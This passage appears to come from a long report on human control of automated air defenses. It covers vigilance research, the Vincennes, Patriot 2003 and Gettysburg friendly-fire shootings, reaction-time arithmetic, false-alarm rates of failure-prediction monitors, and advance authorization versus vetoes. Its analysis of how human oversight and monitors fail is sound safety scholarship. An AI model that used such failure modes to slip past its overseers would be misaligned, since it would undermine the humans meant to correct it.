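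Attentive participants tended to perform better, though the relationship was weak. The best performer spent most of the session watching. The runner-up was distracted for almost a third of the time but returned to the screen at regular intervals, and scored only 1 percent lower. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session.

Cummings and colleagues also found that reactions to system-generated events generally became faster over the four hours, contrary to the usual vigilance decrement. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Some events, such as chat messages and a blinking button, were also much harder to miss than a double step on Mackworth's dial. The experiment shows that a distracted operator can respond well to a clear prompt, but noticing a problem without one is harder.

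### Does the laboratory create the effect?

The psychologist Peter Hancock attributes the vigilance decrement to features of typical laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces do not necessarily share these features. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) contrasts this view with that of Warm and colleagues, who argue that automation makes a decrement more likely because it turns operators into monitors, however good the display is. Warm's group also found a decrement in a drone simulation.

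Hancock's objection has some merit. Volunteers in the classic experiments had no stake in the outcome and nothing else to do, whereas drone crews can talk, stretch and take an interest in the mission. Early research on complex displays like those in air traffic control found no decline in detection over time. Thompson and colleagues report that later studies did find one, with controllers missing more conflicts between aircraft over just two hours.

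Evidence from settings closer to real operations also suggests that the problem is real. Thompson and colleagues describe a 1998 study of Army drone operators in which night flights of eight to ten hours impaired target detection and reaction times, while three-hour flights did not. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation of more than 400 US military drone accidents that listed inattention among the leading causes. Patriot crews also had trouble staying vigilant.

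These findings establish that long watches harm performance outside the laboratory, but not that a Predator crew's detection drops after 30 minutes, as detection did in Mackworth's clock test. The tests before and after a shift measured the combined effect of the whole working day and the sleep before it. Accident investigators see only the lapses that contributed to accidents. The decrement is hard to measure in real operations because calculating a hit rate requires knowing how many signals people missed, and on a surveillance mission usually nobody knows.

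### How drifting attention delays a takeover

If a takeover request is loud, an operator whose attention has drifted but who is still at the controls may respond only slightly later than an alert one. Soldiers in Kelley and colleagues' study took 1.04 seconds to respond in the first quarter-hour and 1.28 seconds by the third. The driving experiments found larger effects when people had their eyes closed or their hands full, and these conditions become more likely as a quiet watch goes on. A time budget based on alert volunteers should allow extra time for them.

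The delay can be much longer when nothing alerts the operator to the problem. The available time starts when the problem begins, so it has to cover both noticing the problem and taking over.

The length of each distraction matters at least as much as the total. Suppose that an operator looks away from the screen 44 percent of the time, like the average participant in Cummings's experiment, and notices a problem as soon as they look back. If each spell away is equally likely to end at any moment, the delays are as follows:

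| Average spell away from the screen | Average delay before noticing | Chance of a delay over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 s | 6% |
| 30 seconds | 13 s | 32% |
| 5 minutes | 132 s | 43% |

The runner-up in that experiment may have done so well because frequent glances keep the delay short, even for someone who is often distracted. The calculation is optimistic, because an operator who looks back may still fail to recognize the problem or hesitate to report it.

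An operator who looks back at the screen can catch a sign of trouble only if it is still there. In Mackworth's clock test, the signal was a double step of the pointer that was over in a second, so anyone who missed it could not catch it later. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when signals stay visible. A persistent warning can therefore let an operator who misses it at first respond late, which is still useful if there is enough time.

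Railways have long tried to detect drifting attention by requiring drivers to hold down a pedal or press a button at intervals. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites early studies that found drivers can learn to do this automatically, even when their vigilance and situation awareness have declined. An operator who presses the button on time may therefore still need the longer warning.

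## What happened when automated air defenses left decisions to their crews?

Air defense crews may watch a screen for hours and then have seconds to decide whether to fire. Their equipment tracks more aircraft than people could follow by hand, but it can't reliably distinguish friends from enemies, so that judgment usually stays with the crew. US crews mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British jet and an American jet during the 2003 Iraq war, and an American jet returning to its carrier in 2024. Each time, someone on the American side had the authority to prevent the shot but misunderstood what the aircraft was or what their own weapon was about to do, only partly because they lacked time.

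### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links a radar to computers, displays and missile launchers, had recorded the Airbus climbing since takeoff. The crew believed they were firing at a fighter descending toward them.

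The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the engagement from the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements, the figures available on the consoles and many of the operators' button presses.

Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for four minutes when the airliner took off. The airport, Bandar Abbas, was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Commanders had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and the crew had standing instructions to label any aircraft coming from Iran as an assumed enemy. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness in the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights,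 and partly to a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

In IFF (identification friend or foe), a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft answers with a code that helps identify it. Aegis received only one code from the airliner, a type that both civilian and military aircraft send. But about three minutes after takeoff, an operator reported a second code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. It had appeared on a separate IFF console and probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had selected the airliner as it departed, and the selection marker followed it across the screen, but the console kept querying the area around the airfield. So for almost 90 seconds, he could have mistaken another aircraft's answer for the airliner's.

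| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | New contact 47 nautical miles (87 km) away at 900 feet | Label it an assumed enemy |
| 6:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles | An operator reports the military code, and others repeat "F-14" |
| 6:51 | About 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Tell headquarters they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 6:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain decides to wait |
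| 6:53 | 11,000 feet at 15 miles | Soon afterwards, an operator begins to report a descent |
| 6:54:05 | About 12,400 feet at just under 12 miles | The captain turns the firing key |
| 6:54:22 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 6:54:43 | 13,500 feet at 8 miles | The missile hits |

One officer stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed it up. The ship broadcast repeated warnings, about half of them on a military frequency, and the crew took the lack of a reply as hostile. The investigators thought the airline pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to listen to the civilian distress frequency.

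The captain heard correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then an operator who was certain it was an F-14 began calling out that it was descending. Several others later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, and some remembered a speed of about 445 knots, but Aegis had shown over 12,000 feet and about 380 knots. The investigators matched the remembered altitude to a real reading from 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell toward the sea.

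Navy medical experts suggested that the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". A stressed pilot can cling to a wrong interpretation in a similar way. The investigators also offered simpler explanations. He may have confused altitude with range on his display, or called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude. The range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were similar numbers at the time, and the range was falling. The investigation could not establish which explanation was right.

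Anyone with a suitable console could have checked the reported altitude. The four large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so someone had to read it from a small console display. The captain usually left that display to others and relied on his senior air-warfare officer, who had the correct figure in front of him but passed on the false report without looking. The officer later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted.

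The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The false reports of a descent came only in the last 20 to 30 seconds.

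The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the captain would have treated an unidentified aircraft much like an F-14, and that the altitude reports probably did not determine his decision. Crist thought the last report might have been decisive. Both supported the captain's decision, given what he had heard.

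The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had tracked the same aircraft. Its captain judged it harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, was not emitting radar signals, and was of a type he did not consider much of a threat to ships. Two members of his crew recalled identifying it as an Iranian airliner carrying pilgrims. They said they had told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it. A crew could therefore read the available data correctly, at least on a ship that was not in a gunfight or in the aircraft's path.

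The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The crew trusted one another over correct data from the system, so Vincennes is a poor example of blind trust in a machine. But the screens that the decision-makers were watching did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which was the most useful fact about it. Crowe recommended adding this information.

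### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, can fire without a human command. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies targets, but an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars*, by the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that also contains friendly aircraft, so it has many more chances to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, and crews used the mode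 against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, the Army had great confidence in it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units engaged targets 11 times. Nine of these engagements were against ballistic missiles. The other two were fratricides, or mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, and killed three aircrew.

In the first fratricide, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed a crew to fire at such a missile in self-defense. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. They accepted the classification, as they had been trained to do.

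Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the batteries keep their launchers in standby. This stopped the launchers from firing but left the computer in automatic mode.

| | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Fires only if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Fires unless an operator stops it |

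Electromagnetic interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare for an engagement and decide later whether to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew toward the false target and switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby.

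The order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, so this was a mode error like those on airliners. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Keeping the launchers in standby as a precaution probably made the mode easier to forget, because they couldn't fire in either mode and so their behavior wouldn't have shown which one was on.

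The battalion could still have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Their displays showed the target as a ballistic missile.

### How a veto can exist only on paper

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defense branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how operators could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team agreed that vigilance was a problem but traced the shootings to decisions the Army and its contractors had made years earlier.

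Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers did not fully fix the fault and crew training did not cover it. After the 1991 war, the Army gave operators less training and put less experienced people in the crews. It drilled them in fixed routines and encouraged them to react quickly and trust the system without question. Operators who have learned that the system is right have no reason to veto its decisions, and if they have practiced only routine cases, they may not recognize an unusual one.

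Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The crew can stop an engagement, but they accept whatever the computer recommends, so the outcome is the same as if they were absent. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines "positive human control" as requiring that the decision to shoot or hold fire come from conscious thought about the situation. In practice, Hawley says, officials have counted the requirement as met when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

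### What the Army changed

The quickest response was to take the decision to fire away from the crews. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so in Hawley's view the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The units did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

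The Army then changed the equipment. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It does what standby was supposed to do, without the same drawbacks. The Army also tried a larger command post at battalion level, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser, to avoid leaving the decision to two people in a van. Vincennes had such a center too, so extra people don't guarantee a better understanding of the situation, and they may take longer to decide.

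Training changed less. Instructors added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley's team demonstrated a course that trained judgment through repeated practice on hard cases. The course had good results, but the Army did not rebuild its program around it. By 2017 the Army had not made training substantially longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

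Hawley reported that mistaken engagements like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. The crews had gone through their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test could not show how the same equipment would perform with expert crews. More than a decade later, Hawley reported that such errors continued to occur in tests, especially when events departed from the script. These later errors suggest that the changes did not solve the problem, though they don't show which part failed.

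### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of December 21–22, 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was directing air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The carrier's jets had just made their first strikes on the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Gettysburg's crew then mistook returning American F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at two of them.

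The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. According to Air Force Times, Link 16, the data link between ships and jets, failed at about 6 p.m. GMT and came back just after 9. As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets still in the air were labeled "unknown".

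Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the ship fired two missiles. The first destroyed an F/A-18 after its crew had ejected. The crew of the second jet used their afterburners to speed away, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The ship had several ways to recognize a friendly aircraft, and most were working badly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Link 16 had been dropping out for days and that the IFF system had several intermittent faults. It sometimes showed old data or failed to match its replies with the ship's other tracking data. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar.

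The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told the new operators the IFF system was failing. An operator unaware of the fault would have reason to treat the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy, even though it meant very little while IFF was failing.

The warning came from outside the ship's watch. At 11:25, the carrier group's legal adviser saw friendly symbols on what the display had shown as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report. According to The War Zone, calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard.

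An immediate order might have prevented the second launch, which came about a minute after the first. Most of the five minutes passed after both missiles had left the ship, so the delay did not cause the loss of the jet. The delay still shows how slowly a group can react even to a clear warning, because someone has to believe the warning and someone with authority has to act on it.

The published accounts don't give a time for the captain's decision to fire. The investigators found that he had low situation awareness, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision was wrong given all the information available. But much of the confusion had built up over the hours or weeks before the missiles were launched. Gettysburg had sailed with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. A few more seconds at the end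 might therefore not have helped, but knowing about the IFF fault at the start of the watch might have.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, according to The War Zone, and found that the IFF problem affected other ships. It also began 15 training initiatives and relieved the captain of command.

### Automation, or training, equipment and command?

Official accounts blame people and organizations more than automation. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shooting to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough. Crowe similarly defended Aegis in 1988, saying it had worked as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types.

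Training is part of Hawley's explanation too, so the disagreement is about how much training can achieve. The official view implies that a better-prepared crew would make human control effective. Hawley is less hopeful, and after 35 years with Patriot he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. Nobody has rerun the 2003 engagements with expert crews, so the evidence doesn't show which view is right. In the Tornado case, even an expert would have had under ten seconds to notice a reason for doubt, check it and stop the launch.

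Faulty identification equipment explains much of the Gettysburg incident, since a working IFF system would probably have marked the jets as friendly. It explains less about Vincennes, where the IFF console seems to have displayed a genuine reply, but its design made it easy to attach the reply to the wrong aircraft. The Patriot computer misclassified one aircraft and reported a missile where there was none. Crews were supposed to catch such errors, but the Army had never tested whether they could.

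Commanders also shaped what the crews knew and expected. They sent Vincennes into the Gulf with instructions to assume that aircraft from Iran were hostile, and they taught Patriot crews to trust the computer. On Gettysburg, reports of the equipment failures were not passed properly up the chain of command. The automation may also have contributed to these failures of command. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also faulted Gettysburg's crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, which is similar to Hawley's diagnosis of Patriot.

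Hawley's conclusion fits Patriot's automatic mode best, because in that mode the system fires if the crew does nothing. Firing from Vincennes took many deliberate human actions. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar beam for guiding the missiles, while a colleague kept pressing the wrong buttons to authorize the shot. Although the crew was confused, people still controlled the firing and made some of the most damaging errors. On Gettysburg, a person also decided to fire, but human approval was a weak safeguard because the equipment had supplied much of the false information that the captain relied on.

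All of this evidence comes from investigations of engagements that went wrong. There is no comparable record of crews who noticed a false track and held their fire, so these cases show how human control can fail but not how often it does.

### Were these handovers?

The captain of the Vincennes had the authority to fire throughout, and Aegis never handed a task over to him, so the incident was not a handover in the strict sense. But his attention was on the gunboats until shortly before he had to decide. He then had the same problem as someone taking over late, because he had to make sense of the aircraft from other people's reports in about a minute.

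The Tornado crew were on the loop, and the computer gave them no signal to take over. It was a missed handover.

In the F/A-18 case, control instead passed from people to the computer. Commanders had put the launchers in standby, which meant nothing could launch until a person acted. The order to ready the launchers removed that barrier and, without the officer realizing it, gave the decision back to the computer.

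Gettysburg's captain also held authority throughout, but when IFF stopped identifying friendly aircraft reliably, that job fell to the crew, who would have had to use flight plans, radio calls and the contacts' behavior instead. They did not know the job was now theirs, much like a driver whose car's automation fails silently. At the change of watch, the outgoing watch also failed to pass on the most important fact.

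It is not yet clear whether automated air defenses contributed to a more recent loss. CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets on the night of March 1, 2026 (US Eastern time), during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation. Early reports blamed a fighter pilot, and if they are right, automated air defenses may have had little to do with the losses.

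## Can a weapon system warn its operator early enough in fast combat?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, and the captain of the Vincennes had perhaps a minute. Crews can train to decide quickly, but they can't change how fast a missile flies or how far away radar first detects it. Against the fastest missiles, no warning can come early enough for a person to think the decision through. With slower threats, a warning can come early enough, but only if the weapon system can detect that it is about to make a mistake, which it often can't do.

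### From the horizon to the ship

A ship's radar cannot see past the horizon, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it is fairly close. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, uses a standard formula for the distance at which the missile appears. With the distance in kilometers and the heights in meters, it is:

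distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 meters above the water and a missile flying at 5 meters, this gives:

4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 27.6 km

Suppose that the ship must hit the missile at least 5 kilometers away, so that the debris doesn't strike it. The missile then travels 22.6 kilometers between coming into view and the last acceptable point of interception. Suppose also that the radar and computers need 10 seconds to detect and track it, and that the interceptor needs 6 seconds to fly out. The rest is available to a person:

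At 300 m/s: 22,600 / 300 − 10 − 6 ≈ 59 seconds

At 900 m/s: 22,600 / 900 − 10 − 6 ≈ 9 seconds

Drivers take over from automation in about three seconds on average, which would fit within nine seconds. But a driver can brake before thinking, while an operator has to identify the contact before firing at it.

The nine seconds also depend heavily on the interceptor's assumed speed. An interceptor that covers 5 kilometers in 6 seconds averages about 830 m/s. The ones in Smith's example are somewhat faster, but the National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes an older ship-defense missile that averages 350 m/s. That missile would need 14 seconds to cover the same distance, leaving the operator less than one second against the faster threat.

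Allowing for a miss leaves the operator even less time to decide. Smith allows ten seconds between shots. To keep time for a second shot at the slower missile, the operator would have to decide within about 38 seconds instead of 59. A second shot at the faster missile is impossible even if the computer fires the first automatically, because the missile would reach the ship before the ship could fire again.

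Attackers can shorten the time further. Smith compared 18 anti-ship missiles and concluded that they should fly lower and faster to get through. At a height of 2 meters instead of 5, the faster missile would leave the operator about five seconds. Ousborne adds in the 1993 article *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* that missile makers were already advertising ways to make several missiles arrive together. If four arrive at once and one person has to judge each separately, the 59 seconds become 15 per missile and the nine seconds become two.

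Better sensors can recover some of the time. Ousborne expected radar upgrades to cut the time needed to establish a track from several seconds to less than one. Raising the radar helps far more. By the same formula, an aircraft at 3,000 meters would have a line of sight to the missile from about 235 kilometers away. If the aircraft's radar could pick out the missile at that distance, the operator would have about four minutes, even if the missile were flying at 900 m/s.

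### How long crews have had

Real crews report similar times. In a *60 Minutes* broadcast from early 2024, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the captain of the destroyer USS Mason described ballistic missile attacks in which the ship could detect the missiles one to two minutes before they arrived, and he had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide what to do. His ship was one of four that had together shot down more than a dozen such missiles.

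In June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, a US air base in Qatar. General Dan Caine said in a briefing, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025), that the Patriot crews there expected to have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail, and only seconds for complex decisions. The crews had known since the morning that an attack was likely. They had pointed their launchers north, and the soldiers outside had turned a key that gave control of the missiles to a lieutenant in the command vehicle, so much of the decision had been made before the two minutes began.

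Attack drones are much slower, but they are small and a crew may notice them late. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* reports that crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide about drones too. They sometimes got an earlier hint of a missile attack, because a surveillance drone tended to appear five or ten minutes before one.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is the last defense on many warships. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts its range at only a couple of miles, against missiles that cover half a mile to a mile every second. A land version protects bases against rockets and mortars. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, it works with radars that detect the incoming round and trace where it came from. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 45 degrees at a target 3 kilometers away would take about 25 seconds to land, and the system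 has to detect it and fire within that time.

| Threat | Time until impact | Time for a person to decide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 92 s | 59 s | Calculation above |
| Sea-skimming missile, 900 m/s | 31 s | 9 s | Calculation above |
| Missile within range of a Phalanx gun | 2–4 s | Practically none | Range and speeds from Defense Industry Daily |
| Ballistic missile at a ship | 1–2 min | 9–15 s | Rev |
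| Ballistic missiles at Al Udeid | About 2 min | "Only seconds" | Iran Watch |
| Rocket or mortar round fired from 3 km | About 25 s | Less than 25 s | Calculation above |
| Attack drone at 50 m/s, first seen at 3 km | 60 s | Often only seconds | Calculation; decision time from CBS News |
| Air combat: missile fired from 40 km | About 31 s | Less than 31 s | Calculation* |

*Assumes that the missile averages 1,000 m/s and that the target aircraft flies toward it at 300 m/s.

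The calculated rows are rough, especially the one for air combat, where both aircraft can turn away and gain time. The reported times come from officers publicly praising their crews for successful defenses, so they show how little time a practiced crew can manage with when the target really is a missile. In the 2003 shootings, the hard part was noticing that the target was not a missile.

### A warning is a prediction

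If an engagement lasts ten seconds, an alarm that sounds when the system fails is too late. To warn the operator in time, the system has to detect that its next decision is likely to be wrong, using the same sensors and software that would cause the error.

The best public measurements of such predictions come from cars. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors that check a self-driving car's planned path and raise an alarm if it seems likely to end in a collision within three seconds. One monitor, RiskMonitor-G, caught 34 to 54 percent of collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84 percent with one every 30 seconds. The planned paths in this test led into a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than they would in a system fit for use.

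Wang and Zhou tried a related task, predicting from their recordings of everyday driving when the automation was about to disengage. Their model caught a third of 308 disengagements, but only a fifth at least one second ahead, with false alarms in about 2 percent of uneventful periods. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used another set of recordings and hid all signs of the driver's own braking and steering from the models, as a real forecast requires. None of the models then did much better than chance, and the researchers suspect that the recordings contain little advance information. Most of these events were drivers' choices rather than machine faults, so the results are only an indirect guide to weapons, but they show how quickly predictions get worse when they have to come early.

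### What false alarms cost

Even a much better predictor would produce mostly false warnings if failures are rare. Suppose that one engagement in 1,000 goes wrong, and that a predictor catches 90 percent of these but also gives a warning in 2 percent of the engagements that would have gone well. In 100,000 engagements:

Correct warnings: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False warnings: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Share of warnings that are right: 90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4%

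| Engagements that go wrong | False alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |

In the first three rows, the same warning becomes less believable as engineers make the weapon more reliable, which is another irony of the kind Bainbridge described. A crew that has seen 22 false warnings for every correct one will probably start to dismiss them, much as people watching for rare signals become reluctant to report them.

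An operator with a minute to spare might check each warning and discard most of the false ones, but a crew with nine seconds needs a fixed rule, such as holding fire whenever the warning appears. Under the assumptions above, that rule would prevent 90 mistaken shots and let 1,998 real threats through. The rule makes sense only if a mistaken shot is more than 22 times as bad as a missed interception. That may be true when a small drone approaches an empty airfield with airliners nearby, but hardly when a missile approaches a crowded ship.

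The failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate probably varies widely by setting. In 2003, two of 11 Patriot engagements were mistakes. If failures were always that common, even a mediocre warning would usually be right. A warning is therefore most useful where the weapon often fails, but an armed force that knows where this happens might do better not to use the automatic mode there.

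### Limits the system can see coming

Warning of some limits requires hardly any prediction. A drone can track its position relative to the boundary of the area where it may attack. If it is flying at 50 m/s and the boundary is 3 kilometers ahead, it can warn its operator a minute before crossing, with almost no false alarms. A system can also report that its authorization is about to expire, that it is running out of interceptors, or that a radar has failed.

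By contrast, when Patriot produced a false track, reporting a ballistic missile that did not exist, its computer had no sign that anything was wrong, so it could not warn its operators. The same applies to the fatal Tesla crash that Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* compares with the Patriot shootings. The car's software apparently could not tell a white trailer from the bright sky, so it neither braked nor asked the driver to. A system can detect some of these errors by comparing independent sensors, but two sensors can share a weakness, and comparing them takes time.

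Warnings about a weapon's operating conditions can come hours early, but warnings about a particular target usually have to come during the engagement. The Gettysburg shooting falls between the two. Nobody could have warned the crew hours ahead which aircraft they would misidentify, but a standing alert on the display could have made the new watch aware of the IFF fault, which nobody had told them about.

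### Deciding before the engagement

Many engineers and officers conclude that people should make their decisions before the fighting starts. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, told Breaking Defense that it is unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99 percent of the time and then suddenly take over. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted that designers hand control back when they don't know how to solve a problem, even though the person may have no chance of solving it either. In 1993 Ousborne already wanted ship crews to control their weapons through rules set in advance, because crews could not react to modern missiles in real time.

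*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general principle. Diplomats and scholars have long debated "meaningful human control", the idea that people should have real influence over what a weapon does. Hepworth and colleagues object that the phrase assumes a fairly simple machine and a person who supervises its every move. They would rather apply the approach many Western armies use with their soldiers, in which a commander sets the aim, the acceptable risk and the limits, and subordinates work out the rest. Armies can do this because commander and subordinates trust each other and understand the problem in the same way. The paper concedes that machines can meet several of this approach's principles only in part.

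An earlier chapter, *Meaningful human command* (2023), proposes "advance control directives", by which people take responsibility for a weapon's actions before it acts. In practice, an authorization has to specify at least an area, a period and a type of target. For example, a captain might allow the ship to fire for the next 30 minutes at anything approaching from one sector at an altitude below 50 meters and a speed above 250 m/s.

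Such a rule would have protected Iran Air flight 655, which was at about 3,700 meters and 195 m/s and so would have failed both tests. But a rule that permitted fire at missiles would not have prevented either Patriot shooting, because the system had reported a missile both times. Prior authorization means the operator doesn't have to decide in the last few seconds, but the weapon still has to recognize its target correctly.

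The authorization can also become outdated. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that control over a projectile depends on how long a decision takes to have its effect and what might change in the meantime. An airliner at 240 m/s covers 2.4 kilometers in ten seconds and about 430 kilometers in half an hour, so a sector that was empty when the captain gave permission may have civilians in it later. Plans can change too. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, commanders reassigned returning strike jets to defend the ships. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors about it. Permission based on that afternoon's flight plan would have been wrong by the evening.

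### What a veto can still catch

A veto avoids part of this problem because the operator can use the latest information. The weapon fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator can think while the system prepares, without delaying the shot as an approval requirement would. If the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight, as Patriot crews can, the six seconds of flight in the worked example raise the time available from 9 seconds to 15. A commander can therefore set limits in advance and keep a veto, and most of the argument is about how much the veto adds.

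A warning adds little if the operator sees only what the computer sees. In a famous counterexample, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose in 1983 not to report an apparent American missile launch because he believed, correctly, that the alarm was false. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who call for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov was deciding whether to alert his superiors, not whether to stop a weapon seconds before it fired. The Patriot crews were in a worse position, because their displays repeated the computer's mistake and they had almost no time to check other sources.

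Operators also need to know when they are allowed to intervene. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks which legal, ethical and technical criteria an operator should apply when there is very little time to stop a weapon's attack. Nobody can work these out in nine seconds, so someone has to settle them in advance, for instance by telling the crew to stop any launch when a friendly aircraft reports being under fire, as one did in the Gettysburg shooting.

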